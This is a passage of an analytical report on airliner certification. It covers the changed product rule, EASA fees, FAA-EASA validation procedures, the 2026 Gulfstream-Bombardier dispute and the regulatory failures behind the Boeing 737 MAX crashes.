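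Because the classification matters so much, companies have a strong reason to keep a change below the next level. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024) shows how far a design can grow without needing a new certificate. The committee, mostly experts from manufacturers and other aviation companies, reviewed past projects, including Airbus's single-aisle aircraft, whose weight and thrust rose by about 30% with no change to the airframe or systems beyond a longer fuselage. That change did not count as substantial. The committee also argued that replacing an aircraft's flight controls with an electronic "fly-by-wire" system would not be substantial by itself, because engineers would mainly have to reinvestigate the systems.

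The report also acknowledges that the FAA's guidance lacks detail in places. As a result, the rule has not always been applied consistently, and some projects have gone ahead without anyone considering whether the change was substantial. The authority has the final say on what counts as new, so manufacturers cannot decide this for themselves, unlike in the example of the €50 million test campaign. But under a vague test, the authority can still treat similar aircraft differently.

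A numerical limit would be more predictable, but it might be unfair. An international group of aviation authorities quoted by the committee pointed out that some manufacturers leave room for growth in their original design and others do not. A 30% increase in weight could require a major redesign of one aircraft and very little work on another. The committee therefore recommended combining several measures of change.

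Regulators and manufacturers also disagree about what to compare a changed aircraft with. If the comparison is always with the latest version, a company can end up with a very different aircraft through a series of changes that are each too small to count as substantial. The authorities' group proposed using a separate reference design to decide whether a change is substantial. If that reference stays fixed, each new change is judged together with the earlier ones. The committee generally opposed using a reference other than the version being changed, but it drafted recommendations in case the FAA adopts the idea.

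The FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (July 2026) recommends a process for public notice and comment on exceptions that manufacturers win because a newer standard would be impractical. This would let competitors see and challenge one another's exceptions. But the addendum also recommends that the FAA stop considering later revisions of the standards when it decides whether a design change is significant. That could make it easier to keep updating an old design under old rules, though neither recommendation binds the FAA.

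### Fees, delays and the cost of a programme

EASA charges manufacturers for certification, while federal funds pay for the FAA's work. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2347* sets EASA's fees from January 2026. For an airliner of 55 to 150 tonnes, which includes the 737 and A320 families, a new type certificate costs about €2.38 million for each year that EASA works on it. The most extensive kind of change to an existing design costs about €0.67 million a year. Over five years, the new design would cost €11.9 million in fees and the change €3.4 million, before adjustments for inflation.

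A manufacturer pays other fees too. A design organisation with more than 7,000 staff pays about €4 million a year for EASA's supervision. The holder of a certificate for an airliner in this weight class also pays €1.37 million a year if the design is European and €0.39 million if it is not.

American companies also pay these charges, because they need EASA's approval to sell in Europe. GAO had previously reported that EASA charged US companies up to 95% of what it would cost to certify a similar European product. In 2018 Congress gave the FAA the power to charge foreign applicants, but officials told GAO in 2022 that they were not using it. Airbus therefore pays EASA in full and the FAA almost nothing, while Boeing pays only for its European approvals. This favours Boeing, but the difference is small compared with the cost of developing an airliner.

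Bombardier launched the C Series in 2008, and Canada issued the aircraft's first type certificate in December 2015. By then the company put the programme's development cost at about $5.4 billion. Five years of EASA fees for an aircraft of that size, at the 2026 rate, would be roughly 0.25% of that cost.

Boeing's 787 gives an idea of how much work the authority does. Boeing launched it in 2004, and the FAA certified it in August 2011. The FAA said its experts spent 200,000 hours on the certification. American taxpayers paid for that time, which would be worth about €69 million at EASA's 2026 hourly rate of €347.

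Neither number measures what certification cost the manufacturer. Bombardier's $5.4 billion includes design and prototypes, which the company would have needed under any rules. The FAA's 200,000 hours exclude Boeing's own engineers, who did most of the work. Comparing the burdens would require knowing how much each company could have saved if no authority had asked for evidence. The companies would still have run some flight tests, because airlines want to know how much fuel an aircraft burns and manufacturers want to find faults before their customers do.

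Delays can cost a manufacturer far more than certification fees, because it has already spent most of the development money by the time it is waiting for approval. Derivatives of existing aircraft can be delayed too. Boeing had hoped the 737 MAX 7, the smallest version of the MAX, would be certified in 2022, but the FAA was still in the final stages of certifying it in June 2026, Shepardson reported.

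The burden is most nearly equal for two companies that apply in the same year with all-new airliners and sell them on both continents. They must meet almost the same rules and produce much the same evidence, although their home authorities may examine it in different depth. Their fees differ by a few million euros a year, too little to decide which company wins. If one aircraft is a derivative, the same law still applies to both companies, but the one with the older certificate may have much less to prove. It can also spread the cost of its earlier certification work over another generation of aircraft, while its rival has to pay for all of its certification work at once.

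## How does one country's aircraft approval count in another?

Once the FAA has certified a design, American airlines can register and fly aircraft built to it. A French or Japanese airline cannot register the same model at home until the authority there has approved the design too. Governments have settled on a compromise between repeating the whole certification for each approval and simply trusting the first authority's decision. Full repetition would make exporters pay for the same work many times over, and with simple trust a manufacturer could gain from having a lenient authority at home.

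### What the Chicago Convention requires

The system is based on the 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation (the Chicago Convention), which had 193 member states in September 2023. Under it, each state sets airworthiness standards and is responsible for the aircraft on its own register. The convention also created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency, which adopts minimum standards. A state whose rules differ from these standards must tell ICAO.

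If an aircraft's home state has certified it to at least the minimum standards, other states must recognise that certificate. An American-registered airliner can therefore fly to Paris without European approval of its design. This duty covers only visiting aircraft. When a French airline buys the same model and registers it in France, European authorities become responsible for it, and the treaty does not oblige them to accept the FAA's judgement of its design.

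The minimum standards are also much less detailed than the American and European standards, so both authorities can meet them and still have different rules on bird strikes.

### Four ways to approve an imported design

The authority that approves a design first is called the certificating authority, and the one in the importing country is the validating authority. GAO's *Aviation Certification* (2024) describes the importing authority's choices. It can accept the first approval as it stands, validate it in one of two ways, or certify the design from the beginning. The time limits below are the ones that apply between the United States and the EU:

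| Route | What the importing authority does | Typical use | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Treats the foreign approval as valid and issues none of its own | Minor design changes, many repairs and replacement parts | None, because nobody has to apply |
| Streamlined validation | Checks that the application is complete, then issues its own approval without a technical review | Lower-risk changes that need a new or revised certificate | 15 working days for a change, 20 for a type certificate |
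| Technical validation | Studies selected parts of the design, then issues its own approval | New airliners, and changes that involve new technology | None |
| Full certification | Examines the whole design again | Rare, because it repeats the first authority's work | None |

The United States has bilateral agreements on aircraft approvals with the EU and 22 other partners. Diplomats negotiate a general agreement, and the aviation authorities then work out the detailed procedures. GAO compared the procedures for the EU, Canada, China, Japan and Brazil and found them similar. All five let the validating authority decide the scope and depth of a technical validation, and none sets a deadline for finishing it.

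### An American airliner in Europe

An American company that wants to sell a new airliner to European airlines needs its design approved in Europe, and the aviation safety agreement between the United States and the EU covers that approval. The two sides signed it in 2008, and it came into force on 1 May 2011, according to EASA's *EU - USA Bilateral Agreement*. The working rules are in FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*. Revision 7 of these procedures took effect in November 2023, and the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement* lists a June 2025 amendment to that revision.

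The company sends its European application through the FAA. It can wait to apply until the FAA has nearly finished, but it may then have to change a completed design to satisfy a European rule. If it applies to both authorities at about the same time, its engineers can plan for both sets of requirements from the start, and the authorities can agree on a single list.

Under Revision 7, every new airliner goes through technical validation. In its application, the company describes the design, proposes which European requirements apply and explains how it will show that the design meets them. It also lists every exemption the FAA has granted, every special condition the FAA has imposed and anything novel about the aircraft. EASA normally applies the airworthiness standards that were in force when the company applied to the FAA, so a company does not face newer rules just because it applies to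 EASA later.

EASA's engineers then meet the company and the FAA to learn about the aircraft, and write a work plan for what EASA will examine. EASA can look closely only at subjects that meet certain criteria, such as new technology, a new exemption or an unfamiliar method of showing compliance. EASA's managers must approve the plan and any expansion of it. An engineer who wants to read a test report must give a reason in the plan, for example that a similar aircraft has had an accident. For everything outside the plan, the FAA decides on EASA's behalf whether the design meets European requirements.

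Two published lists help determine what goes into the plan. One covers significant standards differences. A European rule belongs on this list if a company that already complies with the American rules would have to change the design or the manuals, do further tests or analysis, or accept limits on how airlines use the aircraft in order to meet it. The FAA keeps a corresponding list for European aircraft. The FAA's stricter bird-strike rule for tails fits the definition, because a manufacturer that had tested only to the European standard would have to do more to show compliance.

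The other list covers safety emphasis items, subjects that the validating authority wants to consider on every aircraft of a certain class. A subject may be listed because the rule is new, the two authorities interpret similar rules differently, or there is a known safety problem. In December 2025, EASA (2025) added multicore processors, system safety requirements and the classification of runway excursions (when an aircraft runs off the runway) to its list for American airliners, and removed two items on off-the-shelf electronics. The FAA's list for European designs, *Transport Airplane Safety Emphasis Items List (SEI)* (2025), was in its sixth revision by May 2025.

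A difference between US and European standards does not always lead to a second review. The FAA and EASA expect to understand most differences well enough for the FAA itself to check compliance with the European rule. EASA gets involved mainly where a rule is new, affects something critical and takes engineering judgement to apply.

EASA's pilots usually fly a new aircraft to become familiar with it and to look for problems that nobody could have noticed before it could be flown. They are not supposed to repeat the FAA's tests. EASA also reviews some material that has no American equivalent, including the minimum training for pilots and maintenance staff. When the work plan is complete, the FAA states in writing that the design meets the European requirements, and EASA issues its own type certificate.

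### What the arrangement does for competitors

A European company selling to American airlines goes through the same process in reverse, so Boeing and Airbus each have to satisfy both sets of rules. If the two authorities disagree about what a rule means, the one that wrote it decides, so the FAA cannot help an American manufacturer by interpreting a European requirement leniently.

The process also reduces duplicate work, because a company can use the same calculations and tests for both authorities wherever their rules agree, which they do on most subjects. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a witness told Canada's parliament that if every authority interpreted the same rule differently, a manufacturer would in effect have to recertify the aircraft each time. The witness called common interpretations critical to a "level playing field".

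Each authority keeps its own judgement. It can demand information about a design and order a correction to the aircraft under its responsibility, even if the other authority sees no need for one. This matters for competitive neutrality because a company that persuades its home authority to overlook a weakness must still satisfy a second authority, at least on the subjects the second authority examines.

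The protection is weaker for derivative aircraft. Under Revision 7, EASA must accept the FAA's decision on whether a design change is significant, which affects how much of the aircraft can keep to older standards. If EASA doubts the decision, it can flag the matter for later discussion but must continue the validation. The later review should not reopen the approval unless it uncovers an unsafe condition or a breach of environmental rules. A lenient classification at home can therefore carry over into the foreign market. EASA and FAA's *Bilateral Enhancement Roadmap* (2023), a five-year plan for cooperation, set 2025 as the target for applying the rule on changed products uniformly. In July 2026, the FAA was still receiving recommendations on how to revise its version.

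Validation also delays exporters but not companies selling at home. An American company selling to American airlines needs only the FAA's approval, while its European competitor needs EASA's approval and then the FAA's. The delays even out when both companies export to each other's markets, but a company that must export to survive is at a disadvantage against a rival that can survive on domestic sales.

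### Who checks the authorities

Relying on a foreign authority makes sense only if that authority does its job. ICAO has audited its member states since 1999 under the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme. Its auditors use a standard set of questions to check whether a state has adequate laws, enough trained inspectors and working procedures in areas such as airworthiness, airline operations and accident investigation. ICAO publishes the results, but it cannot fine a state or ground its aircraft.

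The FAA's International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) programme has stronger consequences. Since 1992 the FAA has assessed whether foreign authorities supervise their airlines to ICAO standards. It puts a country in Category 1 if its authority meets the standards and in Category 2 if it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country cannot start new services to the United States, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those airlines' flights under an American flight code. While Mexico was in Category 2, from May 2021 to September 2023, Mexican airlines could not add routes between the two countries, though their American competitors could.

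IASA gives governments a commercial reason to fund their aviation authorities properly, since a country's airlines lose business if its authority is weak. But it mainly assesses how an authority supervises airlines, so a country could do well in it with little experience of certifying a new airliner. ICAO's audits cover certification, but they assess whether a state has a sound system and do not re-examine the design of a particular aircraft.

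The FAA and EASA have agreed to check samples of each other's decisions. Each year, the validating authority is supposed to select some of the approvals it accepted without review and ask for the documents behind them. It should also check a sample of streamlined validations to see whether the other authority classified them correctly. The authorities can use the results to revise their lists of safety emphasis items. In January 2024, GAO reported that, according to FAA officials, the FAA and its partners were still in the early stages of carrying out these checks.

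### Less trust after the 737 MAX

According to GAO's report, American companies submitted almost 4,000 applications for foreign validation between 2019 and 2021, and 75% of them went to the EU, Canada, China, Japan and Brazil. Those five markets bought an average of $50 billion of American aviation products a year, or 52% of the country's aviation exports. The FAA validated about 1,000 new or modified foreign products, over 90% of them from the EU, Canada and Brazil.

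GAO interviewed 14 stakeholders, including manufacturers of aircraft, engines and components and their trade groups. Twelve said that foreign authorities had trusted FAA certifications less since the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The change was clearest in questions about how pilots use the controls and how they will react when something goes wrong. A few stakeholders said that foreign authorities had generally accepted the FAA's findings on these subjects but now asked for more information.

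The stakeholders also gave other explanations for the extra scrutiny. Thirteen said that American and foreign rules had diverged, partly because EASA updated its regulations much faster than the FAA. Eleven thought that some authorities asked for information to learn about new technology. Some stakeholders worried that confidential designs could pass from a foreign authority to the companies it regulates, especially in China. Lost trust cannot be the whole explanation, because GAO had heard similar complaints about excessive requests in 2015, before either crash.

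In 2012, an American company applied for FAA certification of an aircraft and for validation by a foreign authority at the same time. The FAA certified the aircraft in 2018, and the foreign authority validated it 15 months later. The company blamed the delay on staff turnover at the authority and disagreements about rules that were supposed to be the same in both countries. It delivered aircraft late and paid penalties to customers. Another company, an engine manufacturer, thought a foreign authority was requesting data beyond the agreed work plan, but provided it because arguing would have delayed the aircraft that needed the engine.

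This evidence comes mostly from companies that would like faster approvals. GAO chose the 14 by asking knowledgeable people to suggest others, and it warns that their views may not represent the whole industry. EASA and the Chinese and British authorities declined to take part. FAA officials confirmed that some authorities had asked for more data and tests since the crashes, but the FAA did not track how many requests each validation involved. So GAO could not measure how much the extra scrutiny had added to the burden, or how much of it had improved safety. It recommended that the FAA set measurable goals for the validation process and collect the data to assess it, and the FAA agreed.

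If the stakeholders are right, an authority's reputation affects all the manufacturers it oversees. Companies that had nothing to do with the 737 MAX faced more questions abroad because the FAA had certified that aircraft. American manufacturers therefore have a commercial reason to want a strict FAA, but each bears only part of the harm when its own conduct damages the FAA's reputation. The two AI developers in the earlier example faced a similar problem, since an accident at one made customers wary of both.

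### Closer cooperation between the FAA and EASA

The two authorities are still looking for ways to rely more on each other. In their 2023 roadmap, they planned to shorten the lists of safety emphasis items and to extend streamlined validation to small piston-engined aeroplanes by 2026, and to small turbine aircraft, light helicopters and engines in 2027 or later. In March 2026, EASA published a letter on the validation of low-risk products. In an earlier roadmap, the authorities had also aimed for streamlined validation of airliners, but they had not achieved this by 2023, and the new roadmap gives no date for it.

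The FAA and EASA announced further cooperation at their 2026 safety conference in Chantilly, Virginia. AVweb (2026) reported that the agreement covers simpler approval processes for advanced technologies, faster introduction of automated cockpit systems and wider use of operating data when writing rules. The authorities will also share more information on risks such as cyber attacks and interference with satellite navigation, and their leaders will regularly review progress. Early agreement on the rules for a new technology could spare manufacturers from proving the same thing in two ways. But these are commitments to work together, and a new American airliner still needs EASA's approval before European airlines can register it.

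### The Gulfstream dispute

A government's right to review aircraft that another country has approved also lets it keep foreign products out, and an outsider may find it hard to tell a careful review from a protectionist one. The United States and Canada argued over this in early 2026.

Gulfstream, an American manufacturer of business jets, competes with Bombardier of Canada. The FAA certified Gulfstream's G500 in 2018, the G600 in 2019, the G700 in 2024 and the G800 in 2025. Canada had approved none of them by 29 January 2026, when President Trump said that the United States was decertifying Bombardier's Global Express jets and all other Canadian-made aircraft. He also threatened a 50% tariff on Canadian aircraft unless Canada approved the Gulfstreams. Fortune (2026) reported that about 150 Global Express jets were in service on the American register.

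Canada's transport department said in early February that it was working with the FAA and both manufacturers to resolve the dispute while protecting safety and market access (Bloomberg Government, *Canada Seeks to Resolve Gulfstream Dispute After Trump Threat*, 2026). The department certified Gulfstream's G500 and G600 on 15 February, 17 days after Trump's threat. It certified the G700 and G800 on 23 February (Bloomberg Government, *Canada Greenlights All Gulfstream Jets After Trump Threats*, 2026).

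Trump later claimed that Canada had refused to certify Gulfstream jets for ten years to protect Bombardier. The dates do not support the ten-year figure, because even the G500 had held its FAA certificate for less than eight years. The Canadian Press' *Fact File* (2026) called the claim misleading. It quoted John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, as saying that Canada feared fuel could freeze in the aircraft's systems in very cold conditions. He said that an FAA exemption from its fuel-icing rule had let Gulfstream certify the jets first and deal with the problem later. In Gradek's account, Canada had largely rubber-stamped American approvals before the 737 MAX crashes and examined them much more closely afterwards. Staff departures slowed the work further.

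This explanation is plausible. Cold weather is an obvious concern for a Canadian regulator, and under the American–European procedures a new exemption is one of the grounds on which a validating authority may look more closely. But the explanation depends largely on one academic's account. Canada's transport department did not directly answer when The Canadian Press asked whether it had delayed the approvals to protect Bombardier. EASA had certified the G800 in April 2025, so at least one other demanding authority was satisfied with that model.

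The timing of the approvals suggests that the threat worked, although the transport minister, Steven MacKinnon, denied that political pressure had influenced them. If Canada's concern was serious and Gulfstream had not yet resolved it, the threat got the company's aircraft approved with less assurance than Canada had wanted. If the concern was minor, Canada had kept a competitor out for years without good reason. Judging which is closer to the truth would require knowing what new evidence Gulfstream supplied before the approvals, or what conditions Canada attached to them.

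The American threat departed further from the purpose of certification, because Trump did not base it on any defect in the Canadian aircraft. On 7 September, with both countries imposing 50% tariffs on some of each other's goods, Trump threatened to bar Bombardier from the American market again. Xinhua's *Trump threatens to bar Canada's Bombardier jets from U.S. market* (2026) quoted the new condition: "If they want our Market, they must build here". Safety evidence could not satisfy that condition. Making market access conditional rewards safety assurance only while companies that carry it out can expect to be let in.

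## Why did common certification rules not protect the Boeing 737 MAX?

The Boeing 737 MAX is a hard test for the idea that a common requirement stops competitors from gaining by cutting safety assurance. Boeing and Airbus worked under largely harmonised rules. The FAA certified the first MAX in March 2017, and foreign authorities also approved it. By March 2019, two had crashed in similar circumstances, killing all 346 people on board.

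### Boeing's answer to the A320neo

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. Boeing had been considering replacing the 737 with an entirely new aircraft. In January 2011 the head of its airliner business, James Albaugh, told employees that it was hard to find a compelling business case for putting new engines on the 737 instead.

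Boeing changed course within months. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) retells a New York Times account of a phone call that spring in which American Airlines warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. American had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade. In July it ordered 260 from Airbus and committed to 200 from Boeing, half of them 737s with new engines. Boeing announced the 737 MAX in August, with commitments for 496 aircraft from five airlines. One industry analyst estimated that new engines for the 737 would cost about $3 billion to develop, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

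Because the MAX was a derivative, its unchanged parts could keep to older standards. Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX without training in a flight simulator, which is expensive for airlines. The programme's chief engineer described this as a design objective. In a December 2011 contract, Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest later had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million on that contract alone.

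### MCAS and its hazard assessment

The new engines were larger and sat differently on the wing, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). A sensor on the side of the fuselage measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down. It did this without any command from the pilots.

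The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. A false reading from that sensor could therefore cause MCAS to push the nose down in normal flight, and MCAS could activate again after the pilots had corrected the movement.

Boeing counted on pilots to recognise the problem and respond in time. FAA guidance assumes they will react within four seconds. In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no evidence that the company had told the FAA, airlines or pilots about it. Boeing said the rules did not require it to share the documents with the FAA.

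Boeing's engineers first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. In March 2016 managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed, where the aircraft's behaviour near a stall did not meet certification requirements. Boeing did not reassess the system afterwards or analyse what would happen if one or more components failed. The chief engineer, who had approved the redesign, told committee staff that he had not known that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had reacted so slowly.

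In 2015, a Boeing employee authorised to make findings for the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, another authorised employee raised concerns, including one about faulty sensor data, but colleagues discounted them.

### How the FAA and foreign authorities missed it

At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to the 737's existing speed trim system. According to the minutes, emphasising MCAS as a "new function" might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An employee with delegated FAA authority agreed to the plan.

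Hours after its managers approved a redesign of MCAS in 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove the system from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. Courthouse News, citing a 2020 timeline by the Transportation Department's Inspector General, reported that Boeing had not told the FAA's certification engineers about the changes either, although agency staff involved in flight tests knew of them.

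After the crashes, the FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a group of experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities, to review the certification of the flight controls. The group found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the aircraft, according to Insurance Journal (2019). AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) explains that those specialists were too little involved and knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plan for certifying it.

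Foreign validation was poorly suited to catching the mistake because it focused on novel features, and Boeing had presented MCAS as part of an old system. If the FAA misunderstood MCAS, an authority that relied on the FAA's findings was likely to misunderstand it too.

On 28 October 2018, a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air MAX gave false readings and triggered MCAS. A third pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings but not the use of the cut-off switches. The next day, MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times before it crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, false readings triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX. It crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

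### Documented pressure and inferred motive

The House committee's Democratic staff investigated for 18 months and received about 600,000 pages of records. They put production pressure first among five themes, and traced it to competition with the A320neo. Their records establish a good deal about the pressure, but less about why particular people acted as they did:

| Evidence | What it documents | What remains an inference |
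|---|---|---|
| Boeing's reversal in 2011 | Boeing chose a derivative soon after American turned to Airbus | How much the threat from Airbus mattered compared with the lower cost |
| The Southwest contract | Boeing stood to lose money if the FAA required simulator training | Whether the contract influenced any decision about MCAS |
| The June 2013 minutes | Staff chose a description of MCAS that would reduce certification work and training | Whether they suspected that more work would reveal a danger |
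| The request to change the manual | Boeing made it within hours of approving the redesign | Whether Boeing coordinated the two, which the committee could not establish |
| A 2016 survey of Boeing's authorised staff | 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it | Whether the pressure changed their findings on the MAX |

There is also direct evidence that Boeing cut some assurance work to save money. In 2012 it cut 2,000 hours from one type of avionics testing and considered cutting 8,000 hours of engineering simulator work. In 2013 managers rejected an extra airspeed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because the FAA might then have required simulator training. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room to remind staff of the schedule.

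The other two inquiries said less about Airbus. The joint review found signs of "undue pressures" on Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, but its task was to examine certification, not Boeing's business decisions. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General, also noted concerns about undue pressure. It attributed the FAA's "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS to weak guidance on adding new technology to old aircraft, an incomplete grasp of Boeing's safety assessments and poor communication.

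These findings show that Boeing had a commercial reason to keep certification and training to a minimum, and that its staff acted on it. They do not prove that anyone at Boeing knew MCAS was likely to cause a crash and kept quiet to beat Airbus.

### What the common rules left to judgement

After the Lion Air crash, an FAA office reviewed its own certification of MCAS. Its draft report found no breach of the regulations but questioned some assumptions that Boeing had made and the FAA had accepted. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) warned more generally that complying with every regulation does not necessarily make a complex aircraft safe.

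The rule on changed products was part of the problem. The joint review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed it for the flight controls. The review also found that the rule worked well for separate changes but did not adequately cover the cumulative effect of many changes, the way systems interact, or how pilots would cope. Europe has an equivalent rule, so treating Boeing and Airbus equally could not fill this gap. The review recommended that the FAA and other authorities revise their common approach to examine each change for its effect on the whole aircraft and to include criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support newer safety standards.

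The same rule allowed Boeing to build the MAX without a modern crew-alerting system, which displays faults and helps pilots decide what to deal with first when several warnings occur together. Boeing argued that fitting one would be impractical and expensive, and the FAA granted an exception. Every other Boeing airliner family has such a system. According to the House committee, it might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both accidents.

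Boeing also had considerable freedom in assessing hazards. It assumed that pilots would respond quickly to an MCAS failure, so it could treat the failure as manageable and avoid a safety-critical classification, which would have brought closer FAA scrutiny. The FAA could have challenged this assumption, but it did not have the simulator result that contradicted it.

The FAA relied partly on Boeing's authorised employees for that kind of information. At least four of them knew about the ten-second reaction, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. It acknowledged that not every failure to report such information broke FAA rules. But in a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

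Boeing broke a clear requirement in another case. The MAX's certified design included an alert to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing discovered that the alert did not work on more than 80% of the aircraft. An authorised employee consented to postponing the repair until 2020, and Boeing kept delivering aircraft without telling the FAA or its customers. It had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault by the time of the Lion Air crash.

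Aviation authorities could bar the MAX from almost the whole world market, a far larger share than the two-developer example required. That power did not help before the crashes because the authorities did not recognise that the assessment of MCAS was inadequate. Several authorities may also be little more likely than one to notice a cut in safety assurance if they all depend on the same company's account.

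### Would it have happened without Airbus?

The accidents can be explained without competition. Boeing's engineers made a poor design choice, overestimated pilots and lost track of a system that changed late in development, while the FAA had too few specialists and did not ask enough questions. The House committee's two senior Republicans on aviation took a similar view in 2020, saying that the FAA had followed its process and that it and Boeing now had to re-evaluate their assumptions, according to AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*.

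Boeing's 787, a new design launched six years before the A320neo, supports this reading. Authorities grounded it worldwide in January 2013 after two battery fires. American accident investigators found flawed safety assumptions by Boeing, inadequate FAA oversight and serious defects that Boeing's authorised staff had missed. All three problems reappeared with the MAX. But Boeing was also under commercial pressure on the 787, so the comparison cannot show what would have happened without that pressure.

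A company with no rival can also save money by testing less. But it has less reason to hurry, and Southwest would have found it harder to get a $1 million penalty clause from a manufacturer with no competitor. Competition alone cannot explain the flaw in MCAS, however, because Airbus faced the same rivalry and also updated an old design. Boeing was the company trying to catch up, and players in the race experiment were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind.

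The costs suggest that Boeing badly misjudged the risk. In January 2020 it put the cost of the crashes at almost $19 billion, nearly 50 times the largest discount it could have owed Southwest if the plane required simulator training. Avoiding that discount alone would have justified the risk financially only if the chance of such a loss was below about 2%. Boeing had other reasons to avoid simulator training, so the true threshold was higher. But the potential cost of an accident does not deter a company that fails to recognise the danger.

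The evidence shows at most that competition gave Boeing reasons to reduce safety assurance and that the common rules left it room to do so. It is unknown whether the same engineers would have found the flaw with more time and less pressure.

### Grounding and return to service

China, the EU and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash. Foreign authorities had not caught the flaw during validation, but they had independent powers over aircraft in service and could act without waiting for the FAA.

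Boeing changed MCAS to use both sensors and prevented it from activating repeatedly. In January 2020 it recommended simulator training, although avoiding that training had been one of the programme's main aims. The FAA (2021) listed the reliance on one sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee criticised the review, reporting that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

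The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. EASA waited until January 2021, after its own test flights and a review that went beyond MCAS. Unlike the FAA, it let pilots pull a circuit breaker to stop a false stall warning, and it at first barred airlines from using the MAX for certain high-precision landing approaches. EASA also pressed Boeing to add another source of angle-of-attack data.

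### The 2020 law and the crew-alerting deadline

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which strengthened requirements for safety assessments and for studying how crews respond to failures. It also addressed the exception Boeing had won on crew alerts by barring the FAA, starting on 27 December 2022, from certifying an airliner without a modern alerting system.

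Boeing had hoped to certify the MAX 7 and MAX 10, the smallest and largest versions, before that date, but neither was ready. Adding the system would have required redesigning the cockpit, and pilots who also flew other versions might have needed extra training. Boeing argued that having two kinds of cockpit in one family could create risks. Days before the deadline, Congress lifted it for aircraft whose manufacturers had applied for certification before the 2020 law.

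In return, Congress required the whole MAX fleet to have an enhanced angle-of-attack system and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Both safety improvements were close to what EASA had wanted. The FAA's certification of the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026 set the deadlines. Newly certificated 737s must have the improvements from October 2027 and existing MAX aircraft by October 2029, according to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026).

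The compromise made the aircraft safer than the crashed versions, but it also extended the advantage Boeing got from an old certificate. Boeing did not have to include the full alerting system that a newly designed competitor to the MAX 10 would need. The MAX 10 had 1,555 orders, more than 30% of Boeing's outstanding MAX orders. Ryan describes it as the first commercial aircraft to meet the full requirements of the 2020 law, but Congress had already changed those requirements for the MAX 10.

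### Oversight of Boeing in 2026

The FAA has taken back some judgements it had left to Boeing. The FAA (2026) says that before it certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, it carried out or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, pilot behaviour and crew alerts. It also required changes to the flight-control software and a new engine anti-ice system. Quartz (2026) attributes the aircraft's long delay to closer scrutiny after the crashes, manufacturing problems and the anti-ice redesign.

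The FAA still delegates certification work to Boeing. In May 2025 it renewed the authority of Boeing's special unit for three years. Since 20 July 2026, that unit has again issued airworthiness certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, a task the FAA had taken away for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. The FAA (2026) reports that it first tested the change by alternating weeks with Boeing, and found similar production quality whichever of them issued the certificates. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft is fit to fly. As Airways points out, they do not mean that Boeing is certifying its own designs.

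The test is therefore good evidence about production checks but weak evidence of whether the FAA would now catch another MCAS. In 2021 the DOT Office of Inspector General doubted that the FAA's oversight could reliably identify future high-risk problems in Boeing's delegated work, and made 14 recommendations, all of which the FAA accepted. The MAX 7 and MAX 10 received unusually close attention because of the earlier crashes, so a better test will be how the FAA certifies an aircraft from a manufacturer it has no particular reason to distrust.

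## What can China's C919 airliner do with Chinese certification alone?

The Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China (COMAC), a state-owned manufacturer, has collected about a thousand orders for its C919 airliner without European or US certification. The C919 seats up to 190 people and competes with the A320neo and the 737 MAX, which Boeing needed foreign approvals to sell around the world. China's regulator, the CAAC, certified the C919 in 2022, and Chinese airlines have carried passengers on it since May 2023.

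### Flying abroad on a Chinese certificate

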